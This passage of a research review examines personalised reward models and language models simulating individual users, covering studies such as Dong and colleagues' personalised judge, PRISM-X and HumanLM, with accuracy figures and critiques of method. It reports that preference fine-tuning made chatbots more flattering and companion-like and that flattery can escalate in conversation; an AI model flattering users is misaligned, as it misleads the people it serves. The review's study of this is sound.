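Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, keep the weighted sum but do not take the reward models as given. They train a neural network to produce several base functions, each of which scores a response in its own way, and estimate every training user's weights at the same time:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 · φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ · φ_J(x, y)

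Here φ_j is a base function, λ_ij is user i's weight on it, and J is the number of functions, six or eight in the main experiments. Training fits the functions and weights jointly to maximise the probability of the users' recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the functions and weights are trained together, the functions' scores don't need a separate step to put them on a common scale.

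The weights can be negative, which removes the limit proved above. If one function scores detail, a user who likes brief answers has a negative weight on it and can prefer a response that every function ranks lower. But no choice of weights can express a preference for religious answers if no base function's score depends on whether an answer is religious.

For a new user, the system keeps the functions fixed and estimates only the weights. It shows a pair of responses, records the user's choice, updates the weights, and then selects the pair for which its prediction is most uncertain. In simulation, it learned as much from 15 pairs selected this way as from more than 40 random pairs. It represents each user as a list of weights, whereas some other methods turn a person's choices into a written profile.

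The method needs many users' judgements of the same pairs to learn the base functions. PRISM lacks this overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate users instead. For the functions they later tested on humans, GPT-4o played 84 users, each defined by two traits such as "concise" and "humorous", and judged the same 100 pairs in each role. The traits were of seven kinds, including length, formality and politeness, and none concerned politics or religion.

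The human trial had 28 volunteers, according to the main text, though a chart of the results covers 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. The system used the first 15 choices to estimate the person's weights. In the other 15 comparisons, one response was GPT-4o's ordinary answer and the other was a revision of it, selected from a large pool to fit those weights. The revisions had a win rate of 67% (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some volunteers chose the revision almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent.

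Because these labels are first-person, the result is stronger evidence than anything measured inside PersonalLLM. Functions learned entirely from a model's role-play helped predict what some real people liked. But the benefit was smaller than with simulated users of the same 84 types, for whom the win rate was 83% after ten choices and 85% after twenty. The tests differed in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the simulated users' choices depended only on traits the functions had learned to measure.

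It is also uncertain how much of the 67% comes from personalisation. The participants had similar backgrounds and may have shared a taste for, for example, concise and confident answers, in which case the same revision would have done well with everyone. Shenfeld and colleagues did not include a comparison that could test this, such as showing each participant some revisions fitted to another participant's weights.

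## Asking a model to judge as a particular person would

The people in PERSONA and PersonalLLM are invented, so nobody can check their simulated choices against real ones. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran that check with real people. They gave four language models a short profile of each person, asked what that person would prefer, and compared the predictions with what the person had chosen or written. GPT-4 did best, averaging 72.5% accuracy across four very different tasks, against 50% for guessing.

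### Four datasets and one prompt

Only one of the four datasets, PRISM, contains choices between chatbot responses. Dong and colleagues took 1,000 samples from the opening turns of its conversations and asked the judging model which of two responses the participant had rated higher. They left out pairs whose ratings differed by 10 points or less, refusals to answer, and responses the judging model had written.

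The OpinionQA sample has one two-option poll question on each of 15 topics, with answers from 200 respondents per question. The other two datasets test whether a model can recognise an author rather than predict a preference. In Empathetic Conversation, people wrote short essays about upsetting news articles, and the model had to pick which of two essays a given person wrote. The Personal Reddit task is the same, but uses Reddit users' writing.

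| Share of correct predictions | GPT-4 | Command R+ | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 72.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 65.6% |
| OpinionQA | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
| Empathetic Conversation | 59.1% | 54.1% | 50.7% | 52.9% |
| Personal Reddit | 94.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 79.6% |

Dong and colleagues concede that the Reddit task may not measure personalisation at all, because one of the two texts often reveals something that is also in the profile. Without the Reddit task, GPT-4's average falls to 65%.

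For PRISM, the model received the user's profile, the question and the two responses in random order. It had to choose the response the user "would most likely prefer" and rate its certainty from 1 to 100. The profile gave the user's age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment, education, marital status and religion. Dong and colleagues do not list the participants' own descriptions of their values and their ideal AI system among the variables, so the models worked from demographic personas. The OpinionQA profiles added political party, ideology and income, and those for the essays added Big Five personality traits.

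### How much the profile contributed

On PRISM, a model given no profile predicted 68.5% of the participants' choices, so most of the accuracy above 50% did not come from the profile. The caption of that comparison names Command R+, but the figures given for judging with a profile are GPT-4's, so it is unclear which model produced the 68.5%. The profile added 4.3 points if the model was GPT-4 and 3.5 points if it was Command R+.

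Dong and colleagues also tried shorter profiles. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

| What the model knew | GPT-4, PRISM | Command R+, PRISM | GPT-4, OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion only | 72.7% | 67.1% | 58.8% |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 70.6% | 67.8% | 61.2% |
| Full profile | 72.7% | 71.9% | 63.4% |

GPT-4 predicted people's choices between chatbot responses as well when given only their religion as when given all nine facts about them, but Command R+ gained about five points from the full profile. On the poll questions, GPT-4 improved steadily as it received more facts, probably because party and ideology are directly relevant to many political questions but have little to do with most requests to a chatbot.

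The self-consistency ceiling for PRISM is not far above these scores. Kirk and colleagues found a tau of 0.57 between participants' ratings and their direct rankings, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 78% of pairs. The ceiling is probably higher for Dong and colleagues' pairs, because they had removed the near-ties, on which people are least consistent. A score of 73% on PRISM is between the score of a model that knows nothing about the person and that of a person judging twice, but it is closer to the model's.

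Dong and colleagues do not report how OpinionQA respondents split on the 15 questions, so GPT-4's 63.5% may be no better than always giving the majority answer.

### Profiles that do not settle the choice

Dong and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to what they call persona sparsity, meaning that the available facts about a person often have no bearing on the choice. Their example is that knowing someone is a doctor reveals little about what the person likes to drink. An invented pair in the style of PRISM shows the same difficulty:

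> Profile: man, 41, White, born and living in Poland, employed full-time, university degree, married, Catholic.
>
> Question: Can you recommend a novel for a long train journey?
>
> Response A names one crime novel and explains the choice in two sentences.
>
> Response B lists five novels of different kinds, with a line on each.

Nothing in the profile favours A or B. Suppose that among 100 people with this profile, 55 prefer A. A judge that sees only the profile has no way to tell these people apart. Its best strategy is to answer A every time, and it will then be right about 55 of them. In general, if p is the share of people with a given profile who prefer A, the best possible accuracy is the average of

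max(p, 1 − p)

over all the profiles and pairs in the test. A more capable model can get closer to this limit but cannot pass it. Raising the limit requires more information about the person.

### Setting uncertain cases aside

To remedy this, Dong and colleagues propose using the certainty rating that the model outputs with each answer. Their prompt defined a rating of up to 20 as meaning that the profile gave little or no basis for a decision, and a rating above 80 as meaning that it contained "direct and explicit evidence". They counted predictions with a rating of 80 or more as confident and examined them separately. The percentages are again calculated from their counts.

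| Judge and dataset | Share of cases judged confidently | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, PRISM | 12% | 90% | 70% |
| Command R+, PRISM | 15% | 89% | 69% |
| Llama 3 70B, PRISM | 76% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-4, OpinionQA | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4, Empathetic Conversation | 1% | 4 of 4 correct | 59% |
| GPT-4, Personal Reddit | 46% | 94% | 95% |

GPT-4's stated certainty helped predict whether its judgments were correct on PRISM and OpinionQA, but about seven in eight PRISM cases fell below the threshold. The same certainty score also means different things for different models. Llama 3 was confident about three quarters of the PRISM pairs, while Command R+ was confident about 2 of 3,015 poll answers. GPT-3.5 was slightly less accurate on OpinionQA when it was confident than when it was not. Anyone who uses this filter has to set the threshold separately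 for each model, which requires some first-person labels.

GPT-4's confidence on PRISM also probably didn't come from the profile. When Dong and colleagues cut the OpinionQA profiles to religion alone, the number of confident predictions dropped from 480 to 10, as expected if confidence depends on what the model knows about the person. On PRISM the same cut reduced the number only from 120 to 92, and 81 of those 92 predictions were still correct. A person's religion can hardly be direct evidence for that many choices between chatbot responses. Dong and colleagues suggest that one response was so much better than the other that the choice was obvious regardless of who was asking. If so, the 90% mostly reflects pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

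Filtering preference data for confident labels would keep pairs in which one response is plainly better or a group's usual opinion is well known. It would discard the train-journey pair and most other choices about length, tone and format, which a personalised reward model is supposed to learn.

Filtering by confidence would also leave in errors about people who differ from their group. If 85% of people with some profile prefer A, a judge could be justifiably confident in A and still mislabel the other 15%, and those labels would stay in the dataset. Dong and colleagues recommend the filter for evaluating personalised systems when no first-person labels exist, rather than for making training data. Even in evaluation, a system could do well on the confident cases by treating people as typical members of their groups.

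### People guessing for other people

To test whether humans could do better with the same profiles, Dong and colleagues recruited 30 Americans through Prolific. Three workers judged each of 300 cases from OpinionQA, following the same instructions as the models. Their majority vote was right in 190 cases (63.3%), and GPT-4 was right in 187 (62.3%).

Individual workers did a little worse, at 59.6%. In their published abstract, Dong and colleagues call crowd workers "even worse" than the models, which is true of single workers but not of the majority vote. GPT-4 scored 79.2% on 48 confident cases and the human majority scored 71.4% on 42, too few cases to establish a difference.

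Two workers judging the same case agreed 59.7% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Dong and colleagues call this reasonably high consistency, but the profiles evidently left a lot of room for interpretation.

The similar scores of people and GPT-4 suggest that the information in the profile limited how accurately either could predict answers. But both could instead have overlooked the same clues or relied on the same mistaken assumptions. A statistical model trained on thousands of real poll answers might extract more from the same ten facts. Measuring how respondents with identical profiles divided on each question would test this directly. The human comparison covers only poll questions, so it does not show how well people would predict PRISM participants' choices between chatbot responses.

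The comparison does show that human guesses are a poor standard for judging simulated users, because a simulator that matched these workers perfectly would still get more than a third of the answers wrong.

### Past decisions instead of a profile

Later work has tried giving the model better evidence about the person. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the profile with examples of the person's earlier judgements. Its 32 trained annotators compared pairs of responses from HH-RLHF for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with the option of stating no preference. After each session, they watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud. The model received one to eight of an annotator's past judgements, with or without the explanations, and predicted new ones by the same annotator.

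| Share of correct predictions | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three answers | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Model with no information about the annotator | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Model with past judgements, average of all settings | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Recommended setting: eight judgements with explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Dong and colleagues because there are three possible answers. The explanations helped most. Records of what the annotators clicked and how long they spent looking generally made the predictions worse. Some of the improvement was specific to the individual, since predictions based on examples from the annotator being predicted scored 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness than predictions based on other annotators' examples.

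However, a much simpler method did about as well. Always predicting each annotator's most frequent answer, without reading the responses, was 1.9 points better than the model on harmlessness and 4.2 points worse on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some people say "no preference" often and others rarely, so knowing an annotator's habit helps a lot in predicting their answers.

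The results were weakest where an annotator disagreed with the majority of those who judged the same pair, which happened in 20 to 23% of cases. In these cases, the model predicted the annotator's answer about 36% of the time. A judge that follows the consensus would score zero here by definition, as He and colleagues point out, but a random choice would score 33%. Annotators who often departed from the consensus were also harder to predict overall. Pooled training already serves these people worst, and simulated preference data would be most valuable for them.

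Two limitations could make the results look worse than they should. He and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the same pairs twice, so they could not measure how consistent people's own judgments are, which limits how well any model can predict them. The four models, which include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make better use of the examples.

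### Newer models on Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* provides figures for more recent models, but its labels are further from real choices. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a real user and is paired with a list of points that the user's own post suggests a good answer should cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that addresses those points and another that avoids them. The benchmark counts the first as preferred, though the users never saw either response.

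Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score in any of the three subject areas, 75.9%, though it may have had an advantage in judging its own writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74%, and GPT-5.1 between 65% and 71%. The models reached these scores without any information about the user, because many of the points are things most people would want in an answer. Adding the user's raw history lowered the scores.

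Given the list of points, Gemini 3 Flash was right 98 to 99% of the time. A current model can therefore easily compare two responses against known wishes, at least when the responses were written to differ on those wishes. Finding out what the person wants is harder. One way is to summarise the person's past behaviour first. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study with 47 listeners, GPT-4.1 compared two recommendation systems more reliably when given a summary of each person's listening history than when given the history itself.

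### Agreement with the wrong people

Some papers report much higher figures, usually because the human judges are not the users. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) reports that its model judge agreed with human annotators in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80. The annotators, nine computer science graduate students, read a profile and a question and picked the response that was more personalised and useful for the person described. The profiles summarised the posts of users of the social network Bluesky, but the questions came from a separate dataset, so the person in the profile had not asked the question.

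These are third-party labels, like those used to calculate PERSONA's kappa of 0.6 to 0.8. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) also uses third-party labels and reports a weighted kappa of 0.87. Its two annotators scored responses under the same guidelines as a GPT-4.1 judge.

Li and colleagues also tested predictions of real PRISM participants' choices, in an appendix on negative results. They used GPT-OSS-120B, which also served as their judge, to guess what people with various profiles would prefer, and trained five smaller models on the guesses. The trained models reached F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.72. Unlike accuracy, F1 combines the share of predicted preferences that are correct with the share of actual preferences that the model finds, with 1 as a perfect score. Profiles drawn from real people's posts gave no meaningful advantage over invented ones.

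This is probably because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same label to 87.2% of the training pairs whichever kind of profile it received. Li and colleagues attribute this overlap to converting their profiles into PRISM's demographic categories, which removed most of the detail. Their explanation fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 predicted PRISM choices just as well from one such category as from nine.

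## PRISM-X: 530 people compared with their simulated counterparts

Dong and colleagues gave their models little more than demographic categories. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues also gave GPT-4o each participant's own description of their values and of how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then ran the same experiment with the real participants and their simulated counterparts. As a group, the simulated users ranked four chatbots almost exactly as the humans did, but they identified the favourite of the individual they were simulating in at most 40% of trials.

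### Four chatbots, compared blind

The 530 participants came from 52 countries and returned in September 2025. Each completed four trials. In one they could talk about anything, and in the others they talked about their values, a controversial subject or their emotional wellbeing. In each trial, they typed an opening message, saw answers from four anonymous chatbots side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and stated what they would pay for a weekly subscription.

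| Chatbot | What it had learned or been told |
|---|---|
| Base | Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it, with no PRISM data |
| Pooled fine-tuning | The same Llama, after pooled training on PRISM's preference pairs |
| Personalised fine-tuning | The same Llama, trained on the same pairs, with a learned code for each participant |
| Prompting | An untrained Llama (8B or 70B) with a written description of the participant in its instructions |

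The code in the personalised version consists of ten "soft tokens", lists of numbers that take the place of words at the start of the prompt. Training adjusts them until the chatbot's answers fit that participant's recorded choices. In the prompting version, half the participants got a chatbot that was given only their demographics. The other half got one that was also given a GPT-4o summary of their stated preferences and earlier conversations.

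All this information dated from 2023 and could have been out of date. But when Kirk and colleagues showed participants their old statement of what they wanted from AI, 92% agreed that it still described them.

### What the participants chose

From the first answer, participants preferred both fine-tuned chatbots to the base model. The table's two right-hand columns give the odds of choosing each chatbot relative to the base model, before and after adjusting for answer length.

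| Chatbot | Chosen from the opening answers | Average length in characters | Odds against base | Odds, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | 355 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | 355 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Base | 22.0% | 306 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompting | 17.7% | 262 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Pooled fine-tuning gained 6.5 percentage points over the base model, and personalised fine-tuning gained 9.8. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from training on human preferences in general. The remaining 3.3 points were of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). After the full conversations, participants rated the personalised version 5.8 points above the base model and the pooled version 4.3 points above it.

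Length explains much of this. Each additional 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied its odds of selection by 1.57, and fine-tuning had made the answers longer. Adjusting for length removes the pooled version's advantage in the opening choice and leaves the personalised version with a small one. Kirk and colleagues conclude that personalisation does more than lengthen the text. The ratings support this conclusion, but the final rankings don't, because after the same adjustment both fine-tuned versions had 1.19 times the base model's odds of coming first.

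Adjusting for length may also remove some real differences in quality, because a longer answer has room for concrete advice. Even among answers of equal length, participants rated specific, tailored ones highest. They also gave higher ratings to flattery and a companion-like manner, and fine-tuning increased both.

The small margin for personalisation suggests that knowing who gave each label added little here, which matters to anyone planning to simulate individual users. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who ask similar questions may want similar answers, so the pooled version could have learned to suit them from the questions alone. If so, individual labels should help more where people ask the same question but want different answers.

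Personalising with written descriptions worked less well than not personalising, mainly because the resulting answers were shorter. The researchers caution that they did not optimise their prompts and that larger commercial models probably use such descriptions better.

### Two ways to simulate a participant

GPT-4o simulated each participant using their demographics, self-description and stated wishes for AI. It was not given their past ratings, which the personalised chatbot had learned from.

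In the judgement condition, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and ranked the chatbots as that person would, which resembles labelling existing responses. In the dynamic condition, GPT-4o received only the general topic, held its own conversations with all four chatbots for as many turns as the person had, and then ranked them. This is closer to how a developer would use a simulator to replace a human study.

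Kirk and colleagues compared 1,855 trials from 497 people, after excluding trials in which a chatbot failed to respond. The last row of the table shows the self-consistency ceiling.

| | Kendall's tau | Favourite identified |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |
| Dynamic condition | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Judgement condition | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

For the favourite, the ceiling is 43.8 percentage points above chance (68.8% compared with 25%). The judgement condition covers 15.1 of those points, about a third, and the dynamic condition covers 7.3, about a sixth. Measured by tau, the proportions are slightly higher, at 39% and 19%. A tau of 0.22 means that GPT-4o put two chatbots in the same order as the human 61% of the time, and a tau of 0.11 means 55.5%.

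Chance is also a low baseline, because the chatbots were not equally popular. The published odds for error-free trials imply that people ranked the personalised version first about 33% of the time, the pooled version 31%, the base model 20% and the prompting version 16%. Someone who always picked the personalised version would therefore have been right in about 33% of trials, slightly more than GPT-4o was in the dynamic condition. Accuracy in the judgement condition was about seven points above this baseline.

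The ceiling is too strict for the dynamic condition because a person's ratings and rankings in one trial concern the same four conversations, whereas the simulated user had its own. If the person had talked to the same chatbots again, one of them might have given a worse answer and been ranked lower. Participants didn't repeat trials, so the study can't establish how much of the shortfall comes from this variation.

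Different opening questions do not seem to be the cause. In a third condition, GPT-4o began with the human's opening message and then continued by itself. It identified the favourite in about 32% of trials, as it had without the message.

### Why the group result is so much better

To compare the groups, Kirk and colleagues fitted a Plackett–Luce model to each set of rankings. This model extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to longer lists. Each chatbot has a positive worth, w, and the probability that chatbot j comes first among four is

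P(j first) = w_j / (w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4)

Applying the same rule to the remaining three gives the probability of second place, and so on. The worths estimated from simulated rankings correlated with those from human rankings at 0.99 in the judgement condition and 0.98 in the dynamic condition.

As in the earlier example of a 60/40 population, such agreement requires very little knowledge of individuals. A simulator that ignored the profile and picked favourites at random, using the human shares of 33%, 31%, 20% and 16%, would match the group but be right about the individual in only

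0.33² + 0.31² + 0.20² + 0.16² = 0.27

or 27% of trials.

The four chatbots formed two groups, which also makes a high correlation easy to get. A judge that scored both fine-tuned versions 1 and the other two 0 would correlate with the human shares at about 0.98 without separating the chatbots within either group. Length alone might be enough to separate the two groups, because the fine-tuned versions wrote more. GPT-4o's judgments favoured length about as much as people's did, and both also favoured specific answers.

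The simulations did less well on close comparisons. They ranked pooled fine-tuning ahead of personalised fine-tuning in the judgement condition, and prompting ahead of the base model in the condition with the human's opening message, reversing the human order both times. The first reversal is hardly an error, since the human rankings did not clearly separate the two fine-tuned versions either (p = 0.31). But a researcher developing a personalisation method wants to know whether it beats ordinary training, and a benchmark of simulated users could easily give the wrong answer.

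### First place on the list

GPT-4o's rankings depended heavily on the order in which it read the conversations. The researchers shuffled the four chatbots for every trial, so each position should have ranked first a quarter of the time.

| Position | Humans | Judgement condition | Dynamic condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

In the dynamic condition, a chatbot was six times as likely to win from the first position as from the last, even though the prompt instructed GPT-4o not to let the order influence its ranking. People mildly preferred the last position, on the right of the screen.

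Shuffling spreads this bias evenly over the chatbots, which protects the group result, but each individual ranking still contains it. A fixed order would be worse, because a reward model trained on data where response A always came first would learn to favour whatever distinguishes the A responses. A developer could ask for every judgement in several orders and combine the results, though this would take more calls to the model. Kirk and colleagues recommend at least randomising the order.

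### How the simulated users talked

To compare the two kinds of user in conversation, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score their messages on scales from 1 to 10.

| Trait of the user's messages | Humans | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and easy agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the chatbot as a companion | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
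| Natural writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |

GPT-5.4 scored the naturalness of simulated messages less consistently than the other traits, but this inconsistency is too small to explain a gap of five points. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several earlier studies with similar findings, in which models trained to follow instructions were more predictable, cooperative and orderly than human users.

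The prompt may have encouraged some of the repetition. It included an example user whose profile said "I love rock and indie" and who answered a question about music with "I'm more into rock and indie". GPT-4o could reasonably have interpreted this as an instruction to quote the profile. A different example might reduce the problem, but the study did not test one.

A simulated user that repeats its profile is a poor imitation of the person the profile describes. Someone who has written that honesty matters to them will seldom mention it when asking for help with a cover letter. If the simulated user mentions it anyway, the chatbot gets information that the real person would not have given, which makes personalisation look easier than it is.

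The simulated users also resembled one another more than the humans did. Kirk and colleagues converted each user's messages into a list of numbers representing their content and style, then measured the distance between every pair of users on the same topic. The human and simulated distances hardly overlapped in any of the four topics. The reported statistic was above 0.90 for each topic, which means that over 90% of the simulated pairs, but under 10% of the human pairs, were closer together than some cut-off distance. The contrast was sharpest for emotional wellbeing, where people differed most. Part of the similarity must come from GPT-4o's uniform style, and part from its choice of subjects, since some subjects came up only among humans.

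Chatbots' answers to simulated users scored 1.25 points higher for expressing opinions, 0.85 higher for specific detail and 0.41 higher for flattery than their answers to humans. Simulated users in the dynamic condition were therefore ranking chatbot behaviour that the real participants would not have seen.

The two sides of a conversation also influenced each other differently when the user was simulated rather than human. For the fine-tuned chatbots, Kirk and colleagues estimated how much one side's tone predicted the tone of the other side's next message, after allowing for how each had already been writing. When a human's message scored one point higher for flattery, the chatbot's reply scored 0.15 points higher, but with simulated users the reply scored 0.08 points lower. A flattering reply from the chatbot predicted slightly more flattery from both kinds of user.

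The difference was similar for companion-like behaviour. Humans and chatbots each became a little warmer after the other did. Simulated users started out warm and stayed that way whatever the chatbot wrote, while the chatbot became more reserved. These statistical associations don't prove that one message caused the next, but a developer who tested with these simulated users would probably miss how flattery gradually escalates with people.

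A developer who only needs labels for existing responses can avoid the problems of simulated conversation, but not the position bias. The labels would also reflect the preferences that GPT-4o shared with the participants, including the preference for flattery. The main text reports no difference between humans and simulated users in this preference, but in the detailed regression the dynamic users rewarded flattery slightly more.

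### Simulators trained for the task

Kirk and colleagues stress that they tested a widely used but "relatively naive" method, in which a general chatbot reads a person's profile and plays that person. They did not test the best possible simulator, and they name several more advanced systems.

One of these learns from what real people wrote. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, started from the small model Qwen3-8B and a collection of public comments, reviews, emails and chats by 26,000 people. Training a model to reproduce such texts word for word worked badly. It picked up people's tone but often expressed the opposite opinion. HumanLM therefore learns to predict what lies behind a comment, in four steps:

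1. The model reads a profile and, for example, a news report. It writes several guesses about one aspect of the person's reaction: a belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or way of communicating.
2. A second model compares these guesses with the person's real comment and scores them.
3. Reinforcement learning makes guesses like the high-scoring ones more likely.
4. The model also learns to reason from such guesses to a full reply, which the second model scores in the same way.

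On new material, HumanLM's replies matched the real ones 16.3% better on average than those of the best alternative for each dataset. The absolute scores were still low, averaging 13.2 on a scale where Wu and colleagues treat 10 as 10%. The improvement was smallest, at 4.3%, on conversations with chatbots, the dataset closest to the task in PRISM-X, perhaps partly because that dataset had no user profiles.

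Wu and colleagues also tested HumanLM with 111 people recruited online. Each answered questions about their values and style, wrote a response to a Reddit post, and then judged which of three simulated responses was most like their own. They chose HumanLM's response in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the untrained Qwen model and 27.9% for a model trained only on the overall score. Chance would be 33%. It is unclear how many participants found HumanLM's response very close to their own, because the paper gives 55.9% in its introduction and 68.6% in its results section.

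This is first-person evidence that training improves a simulator, but the task was to write a comment. A model could learn what people tend to say about family quarrels on Reddit without learning which of two chatbot answers a person would choose.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated users to stay in character. They had noticed that simulated users drift from their personas. For example, a model playing a depressed patient may be cheerful after one kind remark. They had a second model check each line of dialogue against the persona, and used the share of consistent lines as the reward for training Llama 3.1 8B. Consistency rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 37.6% for simulated patients and 20.6% for simulated students.

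These personas did not describe real people, and language models generated the training dialogues. The human annotators judged only whether a line fitted the description. A simulator can therefore become more consistent without becoming more accurate. It might repeat its profile more often, since that is a safe way to stay in character, but Abdulhai and colleagues did not measure this. They acknowledge that real people change their minds and that their reward may penalise a simulated user for doing so.

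### Newer generators

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a more capable model might do better. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a version of HumanLM. They took 5,000 real chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, gave each simulator the user's goal, and had it hold the conversation again.

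A language model then described each user's behaviour, such as how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. Mehri and colleagues sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group. Their main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical. To find out how low it could realistically go, they also compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

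| Users compared with the real ones | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |

In coding, the best simulators were about nine times as far from real users as real users were from each other, and in writing they were about twenty times as far. UserLM-8b, a small model trained to write the user's side of a conversation, had the best result for writing, but its training data overlapped with the test. HumanLM matched the much larger commercial models in coding but did worse in writing. Combining two simulators that behaved differently came closer to real users than using either alone.

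In *MIMESIS* (2026), training a simulator specifically for realistic variation also raised its scores, from 73.9 to 80.2 on one benchmark of user behaviour and from 92.3 to 94.0 on another.

These tests measure how simulated users talk, so they are more relevant to the dynamic condition than to the labelling of responses. Mehri and colleagues gave their simulators a goal but no personal profile, and GPT-4o was not among the 24, so the results cannot be used to measure how much newer models have improved. Having a current model repeat the PRISM-X rankings would answer this directly. Kirk and colleagues released their simulated data with the matching human data so that other researchers can make such comparisons.

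## How the generator's own preferences reduce disagreement between simulated users

The simulated users that Kirk and colleagues tested talked more alike than the real participants did, and the simulated users with written profiles in PersonalLLM mostly agreed on a favourite response. One possible cause is that a single language model plays every user and its own preferences influence their responses. Another possible cause is that the profiles often contain too little information to determine a choice, as Dong and colleagues argued for PRISM. A better generator would help only if the first explanation is correct.

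### A default plus a shift

Suppose a generator compares responses A and B on behalf of user i. A simple model of its margin, A's score minus B's, is

m_i = d + s · t_i

Here d is the default margin, which the generator would have with no persona. The user's taste, t_i, is the amount by which the persona should move that margin, and s is how strongly the generator applies that taste, where 1 is full strength. The simulated user picks A if m_i is positive and B if it is negative.

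Take a pair with a default margin of 1.0 and two users, Mia and Tom, whose tastes are +1.5 and −1.5.

| Strength | Mia's margin | Tom's margin | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (s = 1) | +2.5 | −0.5 | Mia A, Tom B |
| Half (s = 0.5) | +1.75 | +0.25 | Both A |

At half strength, the personas still change the scores, and Mia's margin is 1.5 higher than Tom's. But Tom's shift of −0.75 is too small to reverse the default, so both users pick A and the data does not show their disagreement. Their picks differ only when s exceeds two thirds, because the size of Tom's shift, 1.5s, must be larger than 1. A developer who records the generator's probabilities instead of only its picks keeps some of the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Mia would choose A 85% of the time and Tom 56%.

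In a large population, the share of users in the minority falls faster than the strength does. If tastes follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the default margin is again 1.0, about 25% of users pick B at full strength, 9% at half strength and 0.4% at quarter strength.

Real people share some preferences, such as preferring correct answers, so a default in the generator is not in itself an error. It does harm when it is stronger than the preference people share or opposes it, or when the generator gives too little weight to individual tastes.

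### When the generator writes the biography

The generator can also influence choices earlier, by inventing the details in a persona. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this by giving language models progressively more freedom to describe the same kinds of people. They sampled 1,000 combinations of age, sex, race and state for each American state, using census data that preserve how these attributes occur together. They then built four types of persona:

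| Type | What the language model adds |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nothing |
| Objective tabular | Income, education, occupation and similar facts, chosen from fixed lists |
| Subjective tabular | Political affiliation, leisure interests and other open-ended entries |
| Descriptive | A free-form biography |

Six open models produced about a million personas in total. A language model then read each persona and answered multiple-choice questions as that person.

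When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and simulated their votes in the 2024 presidential election, the plain census personas came closest to the real result. Each added level of invented detail moved the simulated vote to the left, and the Democrats won every state with the most detailed personas. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted the same way, although the models had probably seen those results in training.

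The map shows that differences between states disappeared, but the personas within a state may still have disagreed with one another, because a state changes colour as soon as one party passes 50%.

The drift also appeared in 20 questions that Li and colleagues wrote on subjects other than voting, such as shopping, education and entertainment. As the biographies grew, the personas became more likely to prefer an expensive green car to a cheap one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. No real people answered these questions, so the results show the direction of the drift but not whether it moved the answers away from real opinion. On 500 questions from OpinionQA, which do have real answers, the effect of persona type on how closely the simulated answers matched the public's varied by topic.

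The biographies suggest a cause, as longer ones were more positive and subjective in tone. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, while hardship was largely missing.

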